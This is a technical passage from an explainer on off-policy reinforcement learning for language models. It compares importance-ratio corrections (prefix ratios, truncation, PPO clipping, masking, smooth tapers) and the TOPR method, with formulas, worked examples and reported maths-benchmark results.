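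If the wrong completion with a ratio of 1/300 has 200 tokens, GSPO's weight is 0.97, which alone would leave the penalty at almost full strength. GSPO's clipping stops the penalty by dropping a penalised completion once s(y) falls slightly below 1. Qwen found that GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, and when Yao and colleagues removed the ratio but kept the clipping, the learning curves mostly overlapped. Both findings suggest that GSPO works mainly by choosing which completions to learn from.

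**Prefix.** The prefix ratio at position t is the product of the token ratios up to and including t:

$$\rho_{1:t} = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_t$$

The product of the ratios up to token t measures how much more or less likely π is than μ to write the text up to that token. Given that text, the product of the later ratios averages 1 under μ. If the signal for token t does not depend on anything after it, leaving out the later ratios keeps the average correct and removes their noise. Precup and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2000 to weight each reward by the ratios for the decisions that came before it.

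In the 500-token example, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the prefix ratio a variance of about 0.6 at token 50, 11 at token 250 and 144 at token 500. Using the prefix ratio instead of the full-sequence ratio therefore greatly reduces the variance for early tokens but doesn't reduce it for the last one.

The unbiased result in the theory does not fully carry over to the algorithms, because they use a different signal from the proofs. The proofs use each token's *advantage*, which is how much the token changes the expected final reward. Zhang and colleagues' method and the two prefix methods below instead give every token the whole completion's score relative to its group, and that score depends on how μ finished the text. Suppose a good opening leads to the right answer 40% of the time when μ continues it and 80% of the time when π does. The stored scores reflect the 40%, and the prefix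 ratio does not correct this because it accounts for how the model reaches a token but not for what the model does afterwards.

### MinPRO: the smallest earlier ratio

Minimum Prefix Ratio (MinPRO), from Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, replaces the product of earlier ratios with the smallest of them. For each token, the trainer

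1. computes the token's own ratio, r_t;
2. finds the lowest ratio among the tokens before it;
3. multiplies the two and caps the result at 5;
4. uses this as the weight on the token's REINFORCE update.

In the four-token example, MinPRO's weights are 1.10, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.26, very close to the exact prefix ratios. The minimum works well here because one sharp drop causes nearly all of the change, but it misses gradual drift. After 200 tokens that are each 2% less likely, the exact prefix ratio is 0.018 and MinPRO's weight is 0.96. The minimum also depends on length, since a longer list tends to have a lower minimum. With normal log-ratios as in the 500-token example, it averages about 0.85 after ten tokens and 0.74 after 500.

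Lei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 maths questions and delayed each batch by a fixed time to make it stale. The table gives average pass@1 over seven maths tests. CISPO weights each token by its own ratio, with the same cap as MinPRO, and M2PO is a clipping method designed for stale data.

| Method | 0–15 updates old | 32–47 updates old | 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
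| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

Most of MinPRO's 13-point lead over GRPO at the middle staleness has little to do with prefixes. CISPO is the fairest comparison, because it differs from MinPRO only in leaving out the minimum. MinPRO beats CISPO by 0.6, 2.6 and 1.7 points, and by 0.9 points on a 14-billion-parameter model at the middle staleness. MinPRO also stayed effective on much older data, scoring 57.2 when the lag reached 256 to 271 updates.

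The most informative experiment replaced the minimum with other summaries of the prefix, on data 64 to 79 updates old. The minimum scored 58.3, the geometric mean 57.3, the arithmetic mean 54.0 and the full product 52.7. The full product is the correct choice in theory, yet it scored lower than CISPO, which leaves out the prefix and scored 56.6. On data this old, the noise in the exact ratio lowered the score more than the bias from leaving out the prefix did.

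Lei and colleagues also tried a method that divides by the sum of the weights, which scored 49.1, and Asymmetric REINFORCE, which uses no ratio and scored 47.2. For their main comparisons, they picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the same tests, so a method that collapsed late in training could still score well.

### EPIC: the prefix ratio as a limit

EPIC, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the exact prefix ratio mainly to decide when to stop learning from a token. It works as follows:

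1. Adding up the tokens' log-ratios from left to right gives the log of the prefix ratio at every position. The trainer already has these numbers, so this costs almost nothing.
2. The function φ(ρ) = ρ − 1 − ln ρ measures how far the prefix ratio has moved. It is zero at ρ = 1 and rises on both sides. Because the ratio averages 1 under μ, the average of φ is exactly KL(μ‖π) for prefixes of that length.
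3. Each prefix gets an allowance for φ, equal to tδ divided by the geometric mean of its token probabilities under μ. The allowance grows with length and is larger for text that μ found unlikely. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.0005 for decreases and 0.002 for increases.
4. Solving for the two values of ρ that use up the allowance gives a lower and an upper bound. For 100 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.8, these are about 0.69 and 1.88.
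5. A rewarded token stops contributing once its prefix ratio passes the upper bound. A penalised token contributes only while the ratio is between the two bounds.
6. Tokens that still contribute get the tth root of the prefix ratio as their weight.

The rule for penalised tokens addresses the instability that old failures cause. Training stops penalising a token once the model has become clearly less likely to write the text up to that token, even if the token's own ratio is still near 1. Earlier tokens in the same completion can still contribute, whereas GSPO would discard the whole completion.

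The root in the last step makes EPIC's correction weak, like GSPO's, so its weights are not exact either. In the four-token example they are 1.10, 0.47, 0.60 and 0.73. When Li and colleagues used the full prefix ratio as the weight instead, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from about 33.3% to 31.3%, a difference of about five answers out of 240. Changing the allowance lowered accuracy more, to 27.1%. In that test they divided by the full probability of the prefix instead of the geometric mean, which left later tokens with practically no limit.

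For the main comparison they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, and averaged three runs on four sets of competition problems:

| Method | Unit of the ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token | 28.65% |
| GSPO | Length-normalised completion | 32.84% |
| CTPO | Prefix | 33.98% |
| DAPO | Token | 35.45% |
| EPIC | Prefix | 39.34% |

CTPO, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses the prefix ratio as the weight and widens its clipping limits with the square root of the token's position. DAPO is a version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, among other changes. It ignores the prefix but still beat CTPO, so the choice of unit alone cannot explain the ranking. Li and colleagues also conclude that the design of the limits matters. They left the other methods at their published clipping settings, which may not suit this experiment, and they too selected checkpoints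 on the test problems.

They also compared EPIC with routing replay, which records the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that processed each token and reuses them during training. This keeps the token ratios from jumping when the model routes the same text differently. GRPO with the higher limit scored 33.98% without replay, and 36.80% and 36.43% with two versions of it. EPIC scored 38.10% in the same test. The main control process's median memory use was 77.5% and 93.0% lower with EPIC than with the two replay versions, respectively.

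Neither study tests the other's method, and their data differ in age. EPIC's data were at most seven updates old, so its lead of more than ten points over GRPO is weak evidence of how it would perform on data 32 or more updates old, where MinPRO pulled ahead.

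## Truncating, clipping, masking and tapering the ratio

EPIC's results suggest that the limits on a ratio can matter as much as the stretch of text it covers. Most methods limit the ratio in one of four ways. Each replaces ρ with a weight w(ρ), so that the update for an example becomes

$$w(\rho)\, A\, \nabla \log \pi$$

where A is the reward minus the baseline, and ρ is the ratio of a token or of a whole completion.

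*Truncation*, or truncated importance sampling (TIS), caps the weight at a constant c:

$$w(\rho) = \min(\rho,\, c)$$

*PPO clipping* comes from Proximal Policy Optimization, and GRPO uses it too. It removes an example from the update once the example's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction:

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ \rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

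*Masking* drops the example whenever the ratio leaves a fixed range, on either side and whatever the sign of A:

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } \alpha \le \rho \le \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A *smooth taper* multiplies the ratio by a factor that shrinks gradually. The factor in *GIPO* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a bell curve in the logarithm of the ratio:

$$w(\rho) = \rho\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln \rho}{\sigma}\right)^{2}\right)$$

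The table gives the weights for c = 2, ε = 0.2, a mask from 0.5 to 5, and σ = 1.

| Rule | Examples | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | Positive and negative | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Truncation | Positive and negative | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| PPO clipping | Positive | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO clipping | Negative | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
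| Masking | Positive and negative | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Smooth taper | Positive and negative | 0.0000002 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.71 |

For the old failure whose ratio has fallen to 1/300, truncation leaves the weight at 1/300, and the other three rules make it zero or nearly zero. The four rules differ mainly in how they weight examples that have become more likely.

The full ratio is correct on average, so any other weight introduces bias. A completion appears in the data with probability μ(y), so weighting it by w(ρ) trains the model as if the current policy wrote it with probability μ(y)w(ρ) instead of π(y). At a ratio of 10, truncation keeps 20% of the correct weight, the taper keeps 7% and masking keeps none. PPO keeps the full weight for a negative example and none for a positive one.

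### Truncation, from statistics to language models

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, studied the cap as a way to estimate an average under one distribution from n samples of another. If h(y) is the quantity to be averaged, the bias is

$$\sum_{y:\ \pi(y) > c\,\mu(y)} h(y)\,\big(c\,\mu(y) - \pi(y)\big)$$

Truncation changes the weights only of examples whose ratio is above the cap. Suppose the old policy μ wrote a completion 5% of the time and the current policy π writes it 40% of the time, a ratio of 8. With a cap of 2, training treats the completion as 10% of π's output instead of 40%. With a cap of 1, which Le Roux and colleagues use for whole completions, each completion counts with the smaller of its probabilities under π and μ. Summed over all completions, these smaller probabilities equal the overlap between π and μ, which shrinks as the model moves away from its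 data.

In return, the variance is at most c/n times the average of h² under π. If the cap c grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than n, the bias and variance both go to zero. Ionides recommends a cap of √n, which also worked well in a model of cholera transmission. For a batch of 512, this cap is about 23. Language-model methods usually use a fixed cap between 1 and 5, so more data doesn't remove their bias. A tight cap still makes sense for training, because one huge weight can damage the model before later samples average it out.

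Lu and colleagues summarise how reinforcement learning adopted truncation for long chains of decisions. Retrace, which Munos and colleagues published in 2016, evaluates a decision using later results, weighted by a product of ratios, one per decision. It caps each ratio at 1 so that the product cannot explode. IMPALA, a 2018 system by Espeholt and colleagues, trained one model on experience from many slightly outdated copies. Its correction, V-trace, uses separate caps for the weight on the policy update and for the ratios that carry later results back.

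A product of capped ratios does not suit long texts. If half of a completion's 500 tokens become 2% more likely and half become 2% less likely, the exact ratio is about 0.90. Capping each token's ratio at 1 discards the increases and keeps the decreases, so the product falls to about 0.006. Language-model methods mostly cap the ratio of a single token or of the whole completion instead.

According to Le Roux and colleagues, Gao and colleagues had combined truncation with REINFORCE by 2022 to train a model that answers questions by picking out passages of text. In 2025 Feng Yao and colleagues applied truncation to the small differences between the probabilities that generation and training software compute. Marek and Ryabinin report that verl, a widely used training library, caps the ratio at 2 by default.

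### Capping the weight and clipping the objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates on each batch of samples. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Take a positive example with A = 1, ρ = 1.5 and ε = 0.2. The two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, so the objective is 1.2. A small change in the model's parameters leaves it at 1.2, and the gradient is therefore zero. Truncation with a cap of 1.2 would give the example a weight of 1.2 and go on raising its probability. PPO limits how much the objective can gain from an example, while truncation limits how hard the example can push.

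For a negative example with A = −1 and ρ = 10, the terms are −10 and −1.2, so the minimum is the unclipped term, −10. PPO ignores a change in the ratio only when the change improves the objective. Making a penalised example ten times as likely worsens the objective, so PPO pushes its probability back down with a weight of 10. Such weights can be noisy, and verl by default drops penalised tokens with a ratio above 3, as Marek and Ryabinin note.

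Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The unlimited ratio averaged −0.39 because it did much worse than random on one task. Clipping averaged 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74.

PPO's bias comes from dropping examples whose probability has already moved past the clipping limit in the intended direction. Among the rewarded examples it keeps, PPO also gives more weight to tokens that have gained probability than to tokens that have lost it. A rewarded token with a ratio of 1.15 gets more than twice the weight of one at 0.5, even though the second token's probability has halved. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, in which tokens that have gained probability get larger weights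 and so gain more. Truncation has the same problem below its cap, which is why TOPR gives every positive example a weight of 1.

### Why PPO stops learning from stored data

At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and PPO clips nothing. If training works, positive examples then become more likely and negative ones less likely, which moves each ratio towards the limit where the example's weight drops to zero. Sampling fresh data returns the ratios to 1, but with a stored data set μ never changes, so a clipped example keeps zero weight unless updates on other examples happen to move its ratio back within the limit.

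A small grid world from Lu and colleagues shows how early clipping can stop learning. The stored data come from a policy that moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. At the start square, the current policy makes each of the two moves that lead towards the goal with probability 0.37. The ratio is 1.46 for each of these moves and 0.54 for each of the two wrong moves. With ε = 0.2, PPO therefore clips all four moves and learns nothing more at the start square, although the policy still makes a wrong move there 27% of the time.

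The limit is much tighter when it applies to a whole completion's ratio. A 500-token completion exceeds a ratio of 1.2 once its tokens become, on average, just 0.04% more likely. GSPO's range for the length-normalised ratio, 0.9997 to 1.0004 in Marek and Ryabinin's list, corresponds to whole-completion ratios of 0.86 to 1.22 for 500 tokens, even though its bounds are much closer to 1 than PPO's.

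In the GSM8K experiment of Le Roux and colleagues, PPO's clipping prevented the collapse that plain REINFORCE suffered, but it also prevented further gains in accuracy as the model moved away from the data.

A possible remedy is to measure the clipping range from a recent snapshot of the model instead of from μ. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) includes in its comparisons a method that corrects each token for the mismatch with μ and applies PPO's clip only to the change since the snapshot. When the trainer refreshes the snapshot, that change returns to zero and old examples can contribute again. For example, ordinary PPO would ignore a rewarded token that is already 1.5 times as probable as it was under μ, but this method uses it until its probability rises 20% above its value in the snapshot. The correction for μ may still need a cap when the data are very old.

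### CISPO: a cap that keeps rare tokens

Limiting the ratio to a range around 1 restricts low-probability tokens the most. With ε = 0.2, a rewarded token that starts at probability 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be a probability of 1.08.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran into this problem with a model that made 16 rounds of updates on each batch. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the points where a model reconsiders its reasoning, but the untrained model rarely used them. Their ratios rose so quickly that GRPO clipped them out after the first update, and they contributed nothing to the later updates on that batch. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, as DAPO does, did not help enough.

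MiniMax's alternative, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), caps each token's ratio and uses the result as a fixed multiplier when it computes the gradient, so no token drops out. This is truncation, despite the word "clipped" in the name, and Marek and Ryabinin treat CISPO and TIS as the same rule once they leave out CISPO's extra features. The general formula also allows a lower limit on the weight, but MiniMax did not use one. A lower limit would stop the weight of an old failure from shrinking to zero, so training would again penalise that failure endlessly.

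MiniMax compared the methods by training Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, CISPO scored higher than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and matched DAPO in half the steps. CISPO also used DAPO's rules for selecting prompts and penalising length, so the cap may not explain all of its lead over GRPO.

Later work supports using CISPO. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax also trained newer models with it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a study in which Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms for language models. Like any cap on the ratio, CISPO's cap introduces bias, which MiniMax describes as slight. Tokens whose ratios exceed the cap still move the update in the right direction, but less strongly than they should.

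### Masking and IcePop

A cap keeps a token with an extreme ratio in the update at a reduced weight. Masking removes the token, on the assumption that a very high or low ratio is a sign of an unreliable example. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model trained with a mask that keeps only tokens with ratios from 0.5 to 5. It favours masking over a cap because excessive ratios make updates noisy.

*Every Step Evolves* (2025) uses the same range in IcePop, the method behind the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T. IcePop's mask compares the probabilities that the training and generation software compute from the same parameters, so it does not measure staleness. A separate PPO clip handles the changes caused by parameter updates.

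In tests on a smaller model with 16.8 billion parameters, GRPO's reward collapsed after 180 to 200 steps. With either truncation or IcePop, the reward kept rising for 600 steps, and IcePop's final score on AIME 2025 was about 6% higher than truncation's in relative terms. The proposed explanation is that truncation lets through small disturbances that build up.

IcePop achieved this by masking only one or two tokens in a thousand. Those tokens came disproportionately from points where the model was undecided, so the bias may fall on choices that matter more than most. Tightening the mask can also destabilise training. Reducing the upper limit from 5 to 2 did so at once, whereas loosening the mask by reducing the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.4 did not.

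*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plotted the tokens affected by IcePop and by a cap on the ratio. IcePop mostly removed tokens with ratios below 0.5, while the cap only lowers high ratios. The two rules therefore affect largely different tokens, and which works better may depend on where the errors are.

Marek and Ryabinin found truncation more robust than masking in a harder test. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on completions generated by a copy of it running at low numerical precision. At one level of precision, truncation stayed stable and reached 51% accuracy on the training problems, while masking collapsed late in training. At a lower precision, truncation reached 12% and masking less than 5%. They ran each method three or four times, and tested masking without IcePop's additional PPO clip.

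Masking can also apply to a whole completion. *Regularized Score Centering* tests a version that either discards a completion or keeps it with its full ratio. This wastes data when completions are long. In the earlier 500-token example, where a typical token ratio was within about 10% of 1, a mask that keeps completion ratios between 0.5 and 5 would discard about 82% of completions.

### GIPO: a smooth taper

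With PPO clipping or masking, a tiny change in the ratio can determine whether an example contributes to the gradient. A taper avoids this jump. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes a taper for language models that gives tokens near a ratio of 1 full gradients and gradually reduces the gradients of tokens further away. It can reduce gradients faster for penalised tokens than for rewarded ones, because penalising a token spreads probability over many irrelevant tokens.

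GIPO (Gaussian Importance sampling Policy Optimization) uses the bell curve given above. The factor is the same for ratios of 2 and ½, at 0.79 when σ = 1. Multiplying this factor by the ratio gives weights of 1.57 and 0.39. The maximum weight is exp(σ²/2). For σ = 1, this is 1.65, reached at a ratio of about 2.7.

If ω stands for the bell-curve factor, the bias is the part of the exact objective that the taper removes:

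$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(1-\omega)\,\rho\, A\big]$$

A large σ brings ω close to 1, which restores the full ratio and its variance. A small σ keeps only examples with ratios near 1. Lu and colleagues stress that the weight never becomes exactly zero, but at a ratio of 0.01 it is effectively zero.

The GIPO experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the stale condition, 88% of the stored samples came from policies at least 10,000 versions old, and one sample in twenty had a ratio above about 4 or below about 1/4. The table gives normalised scores for different widths of the bell curve, over ten tasks with five runs each.

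| σ for positive examples | Same σ for negatives | Half that σ for negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.730 | 0.543 |
| 0.5 | 0.589 | 0.477 |
| 0.2 | 0.542 | 0.445 |

PPO scored 0.180, while Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO), an earlier smooth method, scored 0.412. Wider curves scored higher, and a stricter limit on negative examples lowered the score in every row. Discarding less of the old data, including the penalised actions, evidently helped on these tasks.

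The comparison gave GIPO some advantage because it was tested with six settings and PPO and SAPO with one each, but even its worst setting beat both. On four simpler control problems the gap almost disappeared, and the best version of GIPO scored 0.810 to PPO's 0.791. Lu and colleagues also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters. GIPO learned faster than the other two methods, but each setting was run only once.

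None of these tests involved writing text. GIPO takes the ratio of one robot action at a time, and a separate network estimates how good each action was. Whole completions have much more extreme ratios. The median completion in the 500-token example has an exact weight of 0.08, which GIPO with σ = 1 would reduce to about 0.004. For such completions to contribute usefully to training, σ would have to grow with length, or the taper would have to apply to single tokens, which would introduce the bias of token ratios.

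## Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Truncation and masking give a right and a wrong completion the same weight if their ratios are equal. But a low ratio has different consequences for the two. For a wrong completion, the shrinking weight is what keeps training stable. For a right one, it means that the model learns least from the good answers it is closest to losing. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which Le Roux and colleagues released in March 2025 and presented at the NeurIPS conference that year, therefore uses the ratio only for wrong completions. Its average update is

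$$\nabla J_{\text{TOPR}} = \sum_{y \in T^+} \mu(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \;+\; \sum_{y \in T^-} \mu(y)\, \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\right) R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

The first sum is the update of positive-only fine-tuning. The second is truncated importance sampling with a cap of 1.

If a right and a wrong completion each have 200 tokens, and every token has become 2% less likely, both ratios are 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. TOPR gives the right completion a weight of 1 and the wrong one a weight of 0.018. The table compares these weights with those of other methods, and adds the case in which every token has become 2% more likely.

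| Method | Right, ρ = 0.018 | Wrong, ρ = 0.018 | Right, ρ = 52 | Wrong, ρ = 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance ratio | 0.018 | 0.018 | 52 | 52 |
| Truncation with a cap of 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO clipping | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.018 | 1 | 1 |

A rough calculation shows how much the weight matters for the right completion. Suppose μ wrote it 10% of the time and π now writes it 0.18% of the time. Suppose also that completions are the options of one softmax with many alternatives, the learning rate is 1, and only this completion's own reward counts. Its probability then climbs back to 10% in about 40 average updates with TOPR, compared with about 550 with truncation, because truncation's weight starts at 0.018 and grows only as the probability recovers.

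A wrong completion y appears in the stored data with probability μ(y), and TOPR weights it by π(y)/μ(y). Its average penalty is therefore proportional to π(y), as it would be on fresh samples.

In *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that if training repeatedly penalises an option of a softmax policy at full strength, the option's probability eventually falls exponentially with the number of updates t, whereas with TOPR's weight it falls roughly as 1/t. Under TOPR the probability keeps falling, but each halving takes about twice as many updates as the one before.

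### Four limits, five methods

TOPR is one case of a general formula in which right and wrong completions each have a lower and an upper limit on the ratio. Write $[x]_a^b$ for x restricted to the range from a to b. The formula is then

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y \in T^+} \mu(y) \left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]_{a^+}^{b^+} R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \;+\; \sum_{y \in T^-} \mu(y) \left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]_{a^-}^{b^-} R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$$

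Setting both limits to the same number fixes the weight at that number. The last column gives the main weakness that Le Roux and colleagues attribute to each method.

| Method | a⁺ | b⁺ | a⁻ | b⁻ | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (positive-only) fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ignores wrong completions |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unbounded objective |
| Full importance sampling | 0 | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | High variance, slow learning |
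| Truncated importance sampling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Slow learning |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None listed |

PPO does not fit the formula, because no pair of limits makes a right completion's weight drop to zero when its ratio rises.

The lower limit for wrong completions, a⁻, determines whether training is stable, and a small positive value only delays the damage. If a⁻ were 0.01 instead of 0, the wrong completion in the earlier example, which made up 30% of the data, would always receive an average push of at least 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 times the learning rate. Plain REINFORCE took 100 updates to lower that completion's logit by 30, and this version would take 10,000.

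Setting the lower limit for correct completions, a⁺, above zero guarantees a minimum rate of learning. Le Roux and colleagues connect this to a known weakness of REINFORCE, which occurs even on fresh data. A model that almost never writes a good answer is almost never rewarded for one, so its progress can stall for a long time far from the best policy.

The two upper limits reduce variance at different stages of training. Early in training, a few wrong completions may have very large ratios. Later, right completions tend to have ratios well above 1 because training has made them more likely. The name TOPR covers a range of settings, but the standard version sets a⁻ to 0 and the other three limits to 1, which its designers justify by simplicity.

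### The taper function and the ceiling on the objective

The formula above describes an update, and the next step is to find the quantity that the update climbs. In terms of the ratio ρ, the *taper function* is

$$g(\rho;\, a,\, b) = \begin{cases} a\,\big(1 + \ln(\rho/a)\big) & \text{if } \rho < a \\ \rho & \text{if } a \le \rho \le b \\ b\,\big(1 + \ln(\rho/b)\big) & \text{if } \rho > b \end{cases}$$

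and the objective is

$$J_{\text{TOPR}}(\pi) = \sum_{y \in T^+} \mu(y)\, g(\rho;\, a^+, b^+)\, R(y) + \sum_{y \in T^-} \mu(y)\, g(\rho;\, a^-, b^-)\, R(y)$$

Differentiating confirms this. When ρ is between the limits, the gradient of ρ is ρ ∇log π(y), so the weight is ρ. When ρ is below a, the gradient of a ln ρ is a ∇log π(y), so the weight is constant at a. Likewise, the weight is constant at b when ρ is above b. With a = 0, the lowest branch disappears. The table shows the function's values for three pairs of limits.

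| Limits | ρ = 0.0001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (TOPR, right completions) | −8.21 | −3.61 | 1 | 3.30 |
| a = 0, b = 1 (TOPR, wrong completions) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.30 |
| a = 0.1, b = 1 (a positive lower limit) | −0.59 | −0.13 | 1 | 3.30 |

A wrong completion has a reward of −1, so its value enters the objective with the sign reversed. In the second row, the value never falls below zero, so the most that training can gain from a wrong completion is to remove its penalty. In the third row, the value falls without limit as ρ approaches zero, so the gain from a wrong completion is unlimited, which is the defect of plain REINFORCE.

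Right completions cannot raise the objective without limit either. The taper function never exceeds the ratio, so each right completion contributes at most μ(y)ρ, which is π(y), and these probabilities add up to at most 1. With rewards of +1 and −1, the objective is therefore at most 1 when a⁻ = 0. Le Roux and colleagues prove more generally that the objective is bounded above if a⁻ is zero, and unbounded if a⁻ is positive, unless the data contain no negative rewards.

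The same inequality links the objective to the true expected reward. For right completions, g is 1 + ln ρ, and the logarithm satisfies 1 + ln ρ ≤ ρ for every positive ρ, with equality only at ρ = 1. If no reward is negative, it follows that

$$J_{\text{TOPR}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\rho\, R(y)\big] = J(\pi)$$

J_TOPR equals the true expected reward at the start of training, when π = μ. If both start at 0.5 and training raises J_TOPR to 0.6, the true expected reward must be at least 0.6, even without fresh samples to measure it. Plain imitation of successes has the same guarantee because it is the same update.

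Negative rewards reverse the inequality, so the guarantee needs an extra condition. A wrong completion with a ratio of 1 or less contributes exactly −π(y), its true share of the expected reward. If the ratio rises to 10, the completion contributes −3.3 μ(y) instead of its true share, −10 μ(y). J_TOPR therefore remains a lower bound as long as no wrong completion has become more likely than it was under μ. Training pushes the probability of wrong completions down, but shared parameters can make some of them more likely anyway.

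The ceiling also shows which policy TOPR would reach with unlimited training if the model could set the probability of every completion freely. The first sum is largest when the model writes only right completions, in the proportions in which μ wrote them. The second sum is largest when the model writes no wrong ones. One policy satisfies both conditions, and positive-only fine-tuning would reach it too. In this idealised case, the penalties affect only how training reaches that policy. Any advantage from them must come from limited training, or from what a real model, with its shared parameters, learns about other completions and other problems.

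Le Roux and colleagues identify one such difference in the path training takes. Suppose a batch contains one right and one wrong completion, and the model could also write a third, not in the batch, with probability 0.2. Rewarding the right one lowers the third one's logit by 0.2 times the learning rate. Penalising the wrong one at full weight raises that logit by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. The penalty therefore concentrates the change on the two completions in the batch, whereas the reward alone would also take probability from every completion outside it. The cancellation weakens as the wrong completion's ratio falls, and is almost gone at a ratio of 0.018.

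### The training procedure

One round of TOPR takes five steps:

1. The current model writes several completions for every training problem. This model is μ for the rest of the round, and the trainer stores log μ(y) with each completion.
2. A script gives each completion +1 or −1.
3. For each batch, the trainer computes log π(y) with the latest parameters.
4. It sets the weight to 1 for a right completion. For a wrong one, it takes the exponential of log π(y) − log μ(y) and caps it at 1.
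5. It multiplies the weight, the reward and log π(y), and follows the gradient while treating the weight as a constant.

The last instruction matters because training software differentiates everything by default. If it also differentiated the ratio, the factor ρ ∇log π(y) would become ρ (1 + log π(y)) ∇log π(y). For a wrong completion with a log-probability of −100, the extra factor is −99, so the penalty would become a reward 99 times as strong.

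The main experiments used the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Besides the GSM8K solutions described earlier, the model generated 32 solutions to each MATH training problem, about 240,000 in all. Le Roux and colleagues trained for one pass over each set, with no baseline, KL penalty or early stopping. They divided each completion's loss by its length and used standard *gradient clipping*, which shrinks any update whose size exceeds a set limit. Unlike PPO's clipping, it applies to the whole update and never removes an example.

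The data became very old during that pass. Each processor handled one completion at a time, so if the machine had the usual eight processors and updated the model after every batch, the roughly 120,000 GSM8K completions took about 15,000 updates. However, the learning rate was low, at 5 × 10⁻⁷, so each update changed the model only slightly.

### Comparison with REINFORCE, PPO and DPO

Le Roux and colleagues trained the same model on the same GSM8K completions with plain REINFORCE, PPO, DPO and TOPR. For DPO, they paired correct with incorrect solutions, making up to 16 pairs per problem. TOPR improved quickly and reached the highest final accuracy. DPO also worked well with old data but finished with far lower accuracy than TOPR, while PPO stopped improving and REINFORCE collapsed. On MATH, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's pass@1.

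They also sorted the test solutions into right, wrong and invalid, where an invalid solution lacks the phrase "The answer is" that the script searches for. TOPR was the only one of the four methods that substantially reduced the share of invalid solutions. This accounts for part of its lead, because the script counts invalid solutions as failures, and a model that learns to include the phrase scores higher even if its arithmetic is no better. Learning the format is still useful, and penalties are well suited to teaching it because invalid solutions all lack the same phrase.

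The comparison tests PPO under less favourable conditions than ordinary use. PPO was designed for a few updates per batch, but here it trained on one data set for a whole pass. Le Roux and colleagues also define its ratio over the whole completion, which makes the clipping range very tight for long solutions. REINFORCE ran without the KL penalty that often accompanies it. The results support TOPR for long training on a fixed data set, the case it was designed for, but they provide less evidence about training in which the data is refreshed often.

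### Full weight for right completions

TOPR and truncated importance sampling (TIS) treat wrong completions identically, so comparing them isolates the effect of giving right completions full weight. Le Roux and colleagues built a set of 50,000 completions of which 10% were right. They then changed the baseline to vary the effective share of positives, the fraction of total training weight on right completions, from 1% to 100%. (Both the optimum share and the way a baseline changes it belong to the next section.)

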